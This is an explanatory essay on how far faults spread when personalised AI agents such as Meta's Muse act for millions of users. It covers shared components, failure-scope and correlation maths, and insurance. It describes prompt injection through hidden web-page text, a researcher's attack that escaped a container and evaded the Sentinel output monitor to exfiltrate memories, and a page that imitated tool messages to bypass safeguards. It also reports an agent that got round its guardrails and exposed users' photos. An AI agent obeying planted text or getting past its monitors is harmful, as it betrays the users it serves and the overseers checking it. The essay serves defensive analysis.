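# How far one fault spreads when personalised AI agents act for millions of users

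## What personalised agents share and what they keep separate

An AI agent answers questions and also takes actions through tools and accounts. A personalised agent is one whose behaviour depends on a single user's stored history, settings and connected accounts, so two people who type the same words may get different results. It can read its user's mail, fill in forms on websites, make bookings and pay for them. A company runs all its customers' agents on shared components, and these agents together make up its fleet. A fault in a fleet may harm one user or all of them, depending largely on where in the system it occurs.

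Consumer fleets grew large in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September, and *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as built for billions of people. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press, 2026). He put daily use at around 25% of users, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*, which is about 2.5 million people a day if he meant 25% of all accounts. He also said Meta was building the capacity to serve more than 1 billion people over the next few years. Muse reached the UK on 24 November.

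OpenAI released its agents, called Dots, on 29 September, at first to business customers and to individuals on the Pro plan, which costs at least $100 a month, CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On 2 December the company extended them to the Plus plan worldwide, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Plus costs $20 a month, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. No count of Dots users has surfaced from OpenAI or a major news organisation, and the number of ChatGPT subscribers would be a poor substitute because a subscriber doesn't have to start a dot.

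The third service, Instinct, is a text-based concierge from a US company, Spear Street Technology. It opened earlier in 2026, by invitation only, and its developer was valued at $10 billion in September, according to The Paypers (2026), a payments news site. No user count for Instinct appears to be public either, so Muse is the only one of the three with a published figure for its reach.

### One request, layer by layer

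Suppose a user writes "renew my insurance at the best price". The request is ordinary. Meta names car insurance renewal as a use for Muse, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026).

The user's words go to a language model, which turns them into a plan to find the current policy, collect quotes, compare them and buy one. Muse runs on a model called Muse Spark, and Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, as The Indian Express notes in *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. Every agent in a fleet uses the same model, so if the model tends to treat "best price" as the lowest premium regardless of the cover, it will tend to do so for everyone who asks.

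Besides the model, all agents in the fleet share the provider's instructions and policies, the text and settings that govern how they behave. Meta's policy is that Muse asks before it makes a purchase or sends an email. OpenAI's policy is that a dot working without an assigned task may only read connected apps to look for useful things to do, and cannot send messages or change what is in the apps. Users of Dots can also set their own rules for when the agent acts alone and when it must ask, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*, but the provider supplies the defaults and the code that enforces everybody's rules.

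The stored intent history is the record an agent keeps of what a user has asked for, wanted, planned and done, along with the profile it infers from that record. For the insurance renewal, it might hold the model of the car, a claim from two years ago and a remark in the spring about giving up the commute. Meta says Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once. In one of its examples, Muse remembers the dietary restrictions of dinner party guests, so the history also holds facts about people who never signed up. Each history belongs to one user, and Meta keeps it on a separate virtual machine for that person.

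The agent needs the user's email to find last year's policy, and it may need a login at the insurer to fetch a quote. These connections give it authority, the technical ability to act in the user's name, for example to read, send, buy or transfer. Users grant authority piece by piece, so Muse, for instance, can be allowed to read mail but not send it. Each user's accounts are private, but the software that reaches them can be shared. Dots connect to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins, and two users who link the same insurer presumably go through the same plugin.

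The last layer is the payment method. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card to hide the real card details. Once the user approves, the agent buys the policy with money from that person's account, but the payment goes through a service that many people use.

| Layer | What belongs to one user | What the fleet has in common |
|---|---|---|
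| Model | Nothing | The whole model |
| Instructions and policies | Approval rules and settings the user picks | Defaults, limits, enforcement code |
| Stored intent history | The record and the inferred profile | The software that writes and searches it |
| Connected accounts | Logins and permissions | Connectors and plugins |
| Payment method | The card and the money | The wallet service and checkout rules |

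Some entries in the right-hand column are inferred from the companies' product descriptions. But a company with one product is unlikely to maintain different memory software for each customer, even if every copy runs on its own machine. So no layer is wholly private. A fault in the right-hand column is a common fault, meaning a fault in a component that many users share, which can affect all of them at once.

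### Failure scope

The failure scope of a fault is the number of users it reaches and the harm it does to each before someone stops it. Engineers call this the "blast radius". As a formula:

failure scope = N(T) × h

Here T is the time until someone stops the fault, N(T) is the number of users it has reached by then, and h is the average harm per user. N(T) can only grow with T.

In this version of the insurance example, all the numbers are invented except Muse's 10 million accounts. Every account holder renews one policy a year through the agent, with renewals spread evenly over the year, and a bad change makes each renewal $40 too expensive. About 27,000 people renew each day, so if the provider catches the fault after one day, users lose about $1.1 million. After thirty days, the fault has cost about 820,000 people a total of about $33 million, although no single user has lost more than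 $40. If the provider had used a staged release, giving the change to 1% of users first and widening it only if nothing went wrong, the thirty-day loss would have been about $330,000.

The product alone can mislead. A loss of $1.1 million may be 27,000 people overpaying by $40 each, or 100 people losing $11,000 each, which could ruin some of them. Some harms, such as a stranger reading a medical letter, have no obvious price. And h can grow over time when an agent repeats its mistake on the same user. Keeping the two factors separate is useful because different features of a personalised agent drive them.

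Personalisation mostly affects how much harm a fault does to each user, most plainly through the authority each agent holds. An agent that can only answer questions about insurance can give bad advice, but one with a payment card can also buy the wrong policy. The possible harm depends on what the agent is able to do, whatever its instructions say. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on agents that write software, illustrates this with an incident in which the same failure could have reached both a database and its recovery copies. It argues that a warning in the prompt removes none of the agent's capabilities. Similarly, a shopping agent told to spend no more than $500 can still lose $5,000 if its card has a $5,000 limit.

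Reports of the October call differ on how much users spend. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* puts the average purchase at $200, while Asianet Newsable reports that more than a quarter of users average above $200 per purchase. In either case, a single wrong purchase could cost a user a few hundred dollars.

Giving agents private data also increases the harm, but withholding it makes them much less useful. According to The Indian Express, Dots, like other personal agents, work best with broad access to data, apps and accounts. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love to hand over his administrative chores but withholds his email, banking details and health records. He fears that the agents "could be taken advantage of" or could exceed their instructions.

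Users of a good personalised agent also check less. The product appeals to them because it works while they do something else, and OpenAI advertises dots that find ways to help before anyone asks. Some people already use Muse this way. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that a few weeks after launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, while more than 4 million used it in some way. So roughly a million people used it in a given week without asking it for anything. Approval requests counter the drop in checking, but they make the agent less convenient because it has to wait for the user to answer. Someone who has approved forty correct purchases will also probably check the forty-first less carefully.

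How many people a fault reaches depends on the layers that agents share, not on how much each agent knows about its user. A human assistant who misunderstands insurance harms one employer, however much that employer has confided, but agents with shared layers can all repeat the same misunderstanding.

### Prompt injection and the three kinds of fault

Some faults require an attacker, but the attacker doesn't have to break into any system. Suppose that while collecting quotes, the agent opens a comparison website where somebody has placed text, hidden from human visitors, that tells AI agents to choose a particular insurer. If the agent obeys, it will buy that policy even though its user never asked for it. This is called prompt injection. An attacker plants text in a page, email or file, and an agent follows it as if its user had written it. It works because the model receives both the user's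 request and the page's contents as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which carries the user's wishes. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an agent does what the attacker wanted.

Three kinds of fault serve as test cases in what follows, and each can arise from the insurance request.

A **policy error** is a mistake in the instructions, training or settings that govern every agent in a fleet. Suppose the provider changes a default so that agents rank insurance by premium alone. The error spreads as fast as the release, without an attack and with every agent doing what its provider told it to do. Discovery may be slow, making T in the formula long, because a user with too little cover has no reason to complain until there is an accident.

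An **injected payment** happens when a planted instruction leads an agent to spend or transfer its user's money. The number of victims depends on how many agents read the planted text and the attack success rate. If 50,000 agents read the text and 1% follow the instruction, the attack affects 500 users. Each user's loss depends on the agent's spending limits and whether the user has to approve the payment.

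An **exposed history** is a stored intent history that reaches someone who should not see it. It may be one person's record or the records of a whole fleet. A spending cap does not prevent this, and stopping the fault does not retrieve what has already leaked. In the week before Muse's UK launch, Reuters reported that Muse had delivered a message containing random bank account balances, one of several problems that Meta employees had raised. The Paypers, relaying the report, added that most of the problems seem to stem from a bug that no longer exists. It did not say whose balances they were. This was a small exposed history if they belonged to other people, but a different kind of error if the model made them up.

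People who worry about these faults disagree about where to limit the damage:

- **Isolate users.** The provider should wall off each person's agent, data and credentials from everyone else's, so that a breach of one stays with one.
- **Act on what all users share.** Walls between users do little about a fault in the common model, policies or updates, so the main effort should go into testing those components, releasing changes in stages and stopping bad ones quickly.
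- **Restrict what agents may do with money.** Since no one can prevent every fault, banks, providers and users should keep agents' financial authority small, as JPMorgan Chase does when it blocks outside agents from acting in retail customers' accounts.

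## The view that isolating each user keeps the damage small

Companies that build personal agents expect some to go wrong and use isolation to confine each failure to one user. Many online services keep millions of customers' records in one database, and a single flaw in the software guarding it can expose them all. If each user's agent, data and credentials sit behind a separate boundary, an intruder who gets through one boundary reaches only that user and has to break in again to reach another. In the formula for failure scope, N is 1 for each break-in, however much the agent knew or could spend.

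Isolation also makes attacks less profitable. Someone might spend months looking for a flaw that exposes ten million users' histories, but few single mailboxes would be worth that effort. Isolation limits the damage from accidents too, since an agent that deletes the wrong files can delete only its own user's files.

### How Muse separates its users

Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta's AI lab, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed Muse assuming the agent may be under attack. The request to renew car insurance illustrates this approach.

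The request first reaches the user's own virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer with its own operating system. One physical computer, the host, can run many virtual machines, and software called a hypervisor keeps them apart. The user's virtual machine holds their stored history, last year's policy and the login for the insurer, and Meta says no one else's agent can reach it. The language model runs elsewhere, so the virtual machine has to send out whatever the model needs to plan the renewal.

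A container inside the machine provides a second boundary. It is a closed-off area with its own files and restricted rights, where the agent opens the insurers' pages and runs its programs. Sheasha explains that a program with full administrator rights in the container does not have those rights over the rest of the machine. Meta expects untrusted material to end up in the container, so it keeps the security services outside. One of these services uses separate models to check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats.

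The agent may have to log in to the insurer to fetch a quote, but it does so without seeing the password. AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* describes an agent that handles a stand-in token while a separate program holds the real credential and substitutes it only at the network boundary. A hidden instruction on a web page might trick the agent into revealing its credentials, but the agent could reveal only the stand-in. Link's one-time cards apply a similar principle to payments.

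A separate monitor called Sentinel checks everything the agent tries to send out. According to SiliconANGLE, it looks for an existing rule that authorises the request, and Meta says it asks the user for permission when needed. If a comparison site told the agent to forward the user's old insurance policy to a stranger, Sentinel should stop the message even if the agent tried to obey. Muse also asks before it buys the new policy, and it keeps a record of its past and planned actions that the user can inspect.

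Only the virtual machine's outer boundary limits how many people a break-in reaches. The container, the stand-in tokens, Sentinel and the approval requests all limit how much an agent that has gone wrong can harm its own user, and a design can achieve either kind of limit without the other.

At launch, the isolation only partly applied to Meta's own staff. AI Central points out that company policy, rather than encryption, kept employees out of users' machines. Meta promised to release Muse Confidential VM, a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, later in the year. The encryption would protect users against Meta's employees and anyone who stole the stored data. It would probably do less against an attacker who had taken over a running agent, because the agent has to read the data to do its work.

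### Differences between users, and repairs from the centre

Defenders of isolation can add that users differ, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. Some agents can only read email, while others can also send it or have access to a payment method. Even agents with the same permissions work on different tasks and will never all open the same web page.

Differences between users' settings can greatly reduce the number of people one attack affects. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack works only on users who let their agent send email (60%), have saved a payment method (40%) and have waived approval for small purchases (10%). If these choices are independent, the attack can work on 2.4% of users, which is still 240,000 people out of 10 million. The protection is weaker where everyone keeps the provider's defaults. An attacker also doesn't always have to know the differences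 in advance, since an agent that has accepted a hostile goal can find out for itself which accounts it can access.

The other argument is that a provider that hosts every agent can stop a fault sooner. When a company finds a flaw in software that customers run themselves, it has to wait for them to install the update, and some never do. A provider that hosts the agents can change all the copies itself, so one researcher's discovery can protect every user.

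Meta's reward programme for outside researchers has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. One finding, which earned $90,000, showed that a malicious page could imitate messages from Muse's own browsing tool and get the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now detect the original technique and 100 variations of it. No outside party has confirmed this, and Meta's disclosure gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how well the classifiers would detect a variation Meta had not thought of.

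### What NebuSec reached and where it stopped

The most thorough public test of these boundaries so far was reported on 24 November 2026, the day Muse reached the UK. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* says that NebuSec, a security research group, took control of a user's virtual machine through a single malicious web page.

The attack began when Muse turned the page into a document, which let the researchers run their own code inside the container. A weakness in Sentinel then let them send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server without the user's knowledge. They could also alter the user's data, including those memories. They then used further flaws in Linux, the operating system, to escape the container and take full control of the virtual machine. That gave them login credentials the agent could not access, and Sentinel no longer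 restricted what they sent.

The damage ended at that user's machine. TechRadar reports that NebuSec did not demonstrate access to the host or to any other user's environment. Meta had patched the flaws before the findings were published, and there was no sign that anyone had used the flaws in a real attack.

This is good evidence for isolation between users. The researchers had the highest level of control over one machine, far more than an ordinary user starts with, and still showed no way into another. They also had a reason to look for one, because Meta pays its top reward of $300,000 for an escape from a user's machine into its internal systems. The evidence would be stronger if it were clear how hard they tried. They may have stopped at the hypervisor because they found it secure, or because they thought they had already proved enough.

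The result is bad for isolation within a user's machine. The container, the credential store and Sentinel were not independent defences, because all three relied on the same operating system. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. The kernel enforces the container's separation, so someone who takes over the kernel can switch it off. A virtual machine has its own kernel and relies on the hypervisor to separate it from its neighbours, which may be why the outer boundary held when the inner ones failed. Moving the credentials and Sentinel to a different machine would make them harder to reach from a compromised agent, but it would also put another service outside the user's private boundary.

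The boundary between users stopped the break-in from spreading, but it didn't make the same attack any harder to repeat. Every user's machine ran the same document software and Linux kernel, so until Meta patched them, an attacker could have used the same page against one user after another. If 10,000 agents had processed the page and the attack had worked on half of them, 5,000 people would have lost their histories, even though their machines were isolated from each other.

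Differences between users would have helped little, because the flaws lay in software that was identical for everyone. The attack could work on anyone whose agent processed the page, even without a payment method or a particular insurer. Cost may not deter such attackers for long either. NebuSec used an automated framework to develop its Linux exploits, and as such tools improve, even one person's mailbox may become worth attacking.

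Central repair worked as its defenders say it should, and Meta closed the holes without waiting for users to act. But a patch can't undo the theft of a user's history, and it doesn't necessarily correct a history that an attacker has altered. If an attacker had changed the user's preferred insurer in Muse's memory, the agent could have kept acting on the false entry long after the repair, unless Meta or the user found it.

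### Entry through the user's own devices and consent

Some attackers can avoid the boundaries by posing as the user. On 21 September Patrick Wardle, founder of the Mac security organisation Objective-See, disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that a malicious program already running on the Mac could change an undocumented setting, redirect the user's dictated speech and capture the token that controls the agent. The program needed no special permission from the operating system.

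Infobae's *Meta corrigió de urgencia una falla crítica en Muse* (2026) reports that an attacker with that token could do anything the user had allowed Muse to do, including reading mail, files and the calendar. Wardle demonstrated this by using a compromised session to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona. He didn't need to break the virtual machine's isolation, because the machine runs commands from anyone who holds the user's token.

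Meta removed the setting within a day. David Singleton, an engineer at its AI lab, confirmed the flaw, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. Meta called the risk low, which is partly fair because the victim's Mac had to be infected first, and a malicious program can do plenty of harm there without Muse. But the flaw let an attacker who controlled one laptop also control the accounts and devices the user had connected to the agent. Each infected Mac still exposed only one user, but the flaw increased the harm to that user.

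Another outside researcher found a way into a user's virtual machine. It required the user to ask Muse to process a link to a compromised page and then click "allow" on a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. Meta at first rated the flaw a serious incident, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. A Meta spokesperson said the company had miscategorised the flaw and lowered its rating. Meta also made the warnings more prominent.

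Requiring a click makes mass exploitation less likely, because some users will refuse. But someone who has asked for a summary of a page may treat the notice as just another step towards getting it. A clearer warning should lower the share of users who click. Meta could measure by how much, but it has published no such figure.

Muse could also misuse access without any attacker. According to AI Central's summary of a Reuters report on employees who tested the agent up to launch week, one agent got round its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos. Testers also met repeated forced logouts and monitoring that turned itself off without explanation. Vishal Shah, a vice president at Meta's AI lab, replied that some mistakes were unavoidable, but said his team had designed the whole system with safety, security and privacy in mind. Isolating each user's machine can't prevent an error like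 the photo exposure if the agent already has permission to open the photos.

### When the boundary between users fails

The isolation view depends most on the virtual machine's outer boundary, and Meta's engineers found weaknesses there shortly before Muse launched. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) cites internal posts that describe a sudden rise in reports of "KVM escapes", in which a program breaks out of its virtual machine and reaches the host or other users' machines. An anonymous source at Meta told Koebler that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user into sensitive internal databases at the company. One of the flaws was related to a vulnerability in Linux's virtualisation software that a researcher had made public in July.

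Work to fix the flaws began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted several weeks. Engineers also reduced what Muse agents could reach and limited the network destinations open to their hosts, which would provide a second barrier if another escape turned up. Koebler's source described "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach inevitable. In a reply reported in Punto Informatico's *Muse usciva dalla macchina virtuale prima del lancio*, Meta said it was proud of its work on safety and privacy, had refined Muse through intensive internal testing and its reward programme, and was continuing that work.

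The episode can be read in Meta's favour, since its engineers found these flaws before the public could use the product, and no one has reported an attack that used them. But the search was hurried, which makes it weaker evidence about the flaws that remain. Wardle, quoted in Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari*, warned that a breach of the boundary between users' machines and Meta's production systems could have much wider consequences than an ordinary software flaw.

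Tom's Hardware's *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts* roughly estimates that one host could serve up to 256 users, based on hardware details that Muse itself gave when two people asked. If an attacker broke out of 100 users' machines, each on a different host, the number of victims could rise from 100 to as many as 25,600. An escape that led on to Meta's internal databases would not be limited to the users on those hosts.

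An attacker can sometimes reach other users' data without escaping from a virtual machine. About four months before launch, a researcher obtained conversations and access tokens from several virtual machines that Meta's employees and engineers were using for tests. eWEEK traces the fault to an authentication check that relied on a label on incoming requests. After Meta changed the system's setup, requests from outside could carry the same label. The machines were still separate, but they all used the same check to control access. Meta shut the service down, corrected the fault and paid the researcher $300,000, the programme's largest award. It has not disclosed how many test machines were exposed, what the stolen tokens permitted or whether it revoked them.

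## The view that shared components expose everyone at once

The case for putting the main effort into shared components, rather than into walls between users, is that a common fault causes losses for all users at once. A company with many customers can usually predict its losses well because the customers run into trouble at different times, but this doesn't hold when the same fault affects them all together.

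As an invented example, suppose 10 million people use an agent, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault on any given day, and each fault costs the user $50. If faults strike users independently, about 1,000 people lose a total of about $50,000 each day. On 95 days out of 100, the total falls between roughly $47,000 and $53,000, so the provider could refund everyone affected from a modest daily budget.

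If the fault is instead in a shared component and hits either everyone or no one, each user still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50 on any day, and the average cost is still $50,000 a day. But the cost is zero on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and $500 million on the other one. Such a day comes about once in 27 years on average, with a chance of about 3.6% in any year. A provider that set aside $50,000 a day would need about 27 years to save enough to cover it.

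A user who cares only about the $50 has no reason to prefer one fleet to the other, but the difference matters to whoever has to refund the losses, answer the complaints or repair the damage. A support team can handle a thousand complaints a day, but probably not ten million. Adding users doesn't help. If the fleet doubles to 20 million users, the total loss from independent faults varies slightly less relative to its size, but the common fault costs $1 billion.

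### The variance of the average loss

Real fleets fall between these two cases. To work out where, let N be the number of users and σ² the variance of one user's daily loss, meaning the average squared distance between that loss and its mean. Let ρ be the correlation between any two users' losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. For simplicity, every user has the same σ² and every pair has the same ρ.

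The variance of the total loss is the sum of N individual variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances between users, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average loss per user:

Var(average loss) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As the fleet grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero. The other part, σ²ρ, doesn't contain N, so adding users doesn't reduce it. With ρ = 0.05, the expression in square brackets is 0.0595 for 100 users and 0.0500001 for 10 million. The table gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the average loss, as a percentage of one user's standard deviation.

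| Users | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 24.4% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 22.4% |
| 10 million | 0.03% | 22.4% |

With ρ = 0.05, the average loss across 10 million users is as unpredictable as the average across 20 users whose losses are independent. In the $50 example, the standard deviation of the daily total would be about $1.1 million, compared with about $1,600 if faults were independent.

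However, fleets with the same ρ can face very different dangers. ρ would be about 0.05 in a fleet where a common fault hit all 10 million users on one day in 200,000 and every other fault was independent. It would also be about 0.05 in a fleet where all faults came from a shared component that failed on one day in 500 and hit a random 5% of users each time. Each common fault would cost $500 million in the first fleet and $25 million in the second, where it would happen about every 16 months.

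### A fleet model from the Federal Reserve

Since variance says little about the worst days, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use expected shortfall instead. This is the average loss over the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though their monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. In their model, the harm that agent k causes is

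L_k = a_k J + ξ_k

Here J is a shock common to the fleet, such as a bad model update. It has size M with probability p and is otherwise zero. How strongly agent k reacts to the shock is given by a_k, which averages 1 across a large fleet. The last term, ξ_k, is harm specific to agent k. It is independent across agents and has mean μ.

Their Theorem 2.4 concerns the average harm per agent as the fleet grows without limit. The individual terms average out to μ, much as a long run of coin tosses averages out to half heads, so the shock is the only thing left to chance. Let τ mark the point where the worst outcomes begin, so that τ = 0.95 for the worst 5%. If p is no greater than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall approaches

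Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

The ordinary expected loss is only Mp + μ. Neither expression depends on the number of agents. Without a common shock, both equal μ, and a large enough fleet almost never has a bad day.

Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with M = 1, μ = 0.15, p = 0.03 and τ = 0.95. The shock accounts for three-fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, against an expected loss of 0.18. Their simulation of up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752. The gap between expected shortfall and expected loss also depends on how much of the tail is averaged. If the fault in the $50 example is common to all users, the worst 5% of days cost $1 million on average and the worst 0.01% cost $500 million.

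The theorem assumes a common shock, so it can't show that any real fleet has one. It shows that if such a shock exists, adding agents doesn't remedy it. The paper describes all its numbers as illustrative and calibration to real fleets as a largely unsolved problem. A fleet may have had only one fleet-wide failure, or none, so the most important parameter is the hardest to estimate.

Some harm can't be reversed, such as a transfer that nobody can recall. In the basic model, the only ways to lower the floor for such harm are to prevent the action or to reduce the share of agents that the shock can reach. Detection after the event doesn't lower it. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the floor is 0.304 when the shock reaches the whole fleet, and it would be 0.157 if the shock reached half. The paper counts staged release as a way to reduce the share reached.

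In their work, isolation helps in a narrower case, when a compromise spreads from agent to agent. Dividing the fleet into 16 sealed segments can then cut the largest outbreak from about 80% of agents to 5%, provided the outbreak starts in one place. An attacker who starts one in every segment still reaches 80%, and a bad update arrives in every segment at once.

### When different models make the same mistake

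The case against uniform agents is older than the consumer fleets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that homogeneity, where many agents use the same or similar models, can cause correlated failures. Its remedies include diversifying the models, monitoring agents for correlated behaviour and introducing model updates gradually. It also calls for stronger security in systems that many others depend on.

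*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies a similar argument to backups. Agents that run on the same model can all fail on the same input, so using one to check another may add little protection. Suppose an agent obeys 1% of planted instructions and a checking model misses 1% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 instruction in 10,000 gets past both, but if they make the same mistakes, 1 in 100 does. The separate models that screen Muse's inputs and outputs are therefore most useful if they fail on different inputs from the main model.

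In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether buying models from different companies leads to different mistakes in trading decisions. They gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained. They then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

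The remainders matched more closely in more capable pairs, whether the researchers measured capability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's preferences between answers (p = 0.001), or by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.001). Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference (p = 0.39 and p = 0.28). The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a ρ of about 0.48, almost ten times the value in the table above.

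The finding about companies is weaker than it looks. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and its 21 pairwise results cover seven of them. Only three of those results pair models from the same company, which is too few to rule out a substantial company effect. Because each model appears in six pairs, the results also aren't independent, and the p-values for capability may overstate the certainty. A matching remainder isn't always a shared mistake either, since two good traders may respond sensibly to the same price trend.

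Other evidence supports the idea of shared mistakes more directly. Kim and colleagues, cited by Ross and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models and found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. They attributed this to shared architectures, so how a model is built does seem to matter.

### From simulated markets to personal agents

Ross and colleagues also put models into a simulated market for one asset, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Each simulation used only one model family. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value rose from $100 to $120 and then fell to $90. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as models replaced more of the random traders. Similar behaviour helped here because the models reached the same correct answer.

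The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the level with random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% under neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest capability scores of the three.

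These numbers should not carry over to personal agents. Each trade in a market moves the price that others see, so errors can compound, while one user's bad insurance policy hardly affects the next user's premium. Personal agents also read different mail and do different tasks, so they have less information in common than traders who all receive the same eight comments. The paper describes it as an open question whether the pattern holds outside its simplified market.

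The same mechanism could partly apply to personalised agents. If several comparison sites repeated a false claim about an insurer, agents shopping for insurance might all accept it, much as the simulated traders accepted the comments. This would affect only people buying that kind of insurance, and only if their agents relied on those sites. Within one fleet, every agent uses the same model, so the error could spread without different models having to respond alike.

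### What mixing providers can achieve

Suppose the fleet in the $50 example serves half its users with one company's model and half with another's, and each model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, the fleet loses $250 million on about one day in 5,000 and $500 million on only one day in 100 million. The average loss is still $50,000 a day. But if each model fails on half the days when the other does, the $500 million loss comes on one day in 20,000, which is half as often as with a single model.

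How much mixing helps therefore depends on the source of the fault. A bad release from one company changes only that company's models, as when OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Mixing gives much less protection against false information that both models treat as true, and none against a bug in the provider's own payment software if all users share that software.

Ross and colleagues express this as a formula in an appendix. They split the variance of the remainder into a part shared by agents of one model family (σ_a²), a part shared by all agents because they face the same conditions (σ_p²), and a part specific to each agent. Agents of different families share only σ_p², so the correlation between them is σ_p² divided by the total variance. If σ_a² were 3% of the total and σ_p² 2%, a fleet with one model would have a correlation of ρ = 0.05. Mixing two equally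 common families would lower the average to 0.035, and no number of families could bring it below 0.02.

This calculation assumes that different families have unrelated habits, but the same researchers' trading experiment gives reason to doubt this. The researchers conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure. That conclusion is too strong given the three same-company pairs, and they never simulated a market with mixed models.

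Evidence also suggests that models from different companies can behave differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who had populations of agents play a repeated cooperation game. Agents running on Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Those on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, while those on Gemini often stayed below 60%. This doesn't establish that the models would fail at different times, and all three models are now old.

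Different AI models can develop a common risk by reacting to one another. An extension of Nagaraj and Lee's model removes every shared component but lets agents copy each other more under stress. The expected shortfall is 0.292, against an expected loss of 0.173. This risk matters more for trading agents than for personal agents, which mostly deal with websites, though it could become relevant if personal agents began to negotiate with each other.

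But a provider that mixed models would have to test, secure and update each one, and would lose some of the predictability of using only one. A second model could still be worthwhile for a narrow job such as checking large payments, where it wouldn't have to run the whole agent.

### How insurers treat accumulated losses

Insurers have long dealt with losses that happen together. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) apply insurers' methods to AI agents used by businesses. They warn of accumulation risk, the possibility that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Their main example is the market for AI models used by businesses, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of use. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance, but the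 coauthors include people from insurers, universities and AI companies.

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula in which an insurer starts with the expected loss, adjusts it for the system's design and the business sector, and adds a charge for accumulation risk. The $50 example suggests why that charge can be large. Expected losses are about $18 million a year whether faults are independent or common, but to cover the common fault, the insurer needs access to $500 million at any time. If keeping that money available cost 10% a year, an invented rate, it would add $50 million to the annual premium.

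For now, insurers mostly avoid the risk by excluding losses caused by large failures at the companies that supply the models and by keeping maximum payouts low. The dedicated AI policies that Trout and colleagues describe pay at most $50 million, a tenth of the loss in the example. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. A bigger obstacle than the size of the losses is that insurers can't see how much of their business depends on the same few suppliers, which Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks systematically.

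The wording of a policy can matter as much as its limit. An aggregation clause determines whether related losses count as one claim or many. Suppose a policy pays only the part of each claim above $100. If ten million losses of $50 count as separate claims, the insurer pays nothing, but if they count as one claim for $500 million, it pays up to the policy's limit. Exclusions also matter, because someone has to establish whether the supplier's model or the customer's own software caused the loss, which may be impossible without detailed logs.

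Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, though they expect this to change quickly. They point out that most companies building applications keep a backup model from another supplier. A backup works well when a model goes offline, but is less useful when the model keeps running and gives wrong answers, because the company first has to notice the errors.

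### The reply that nobody has measured ρ

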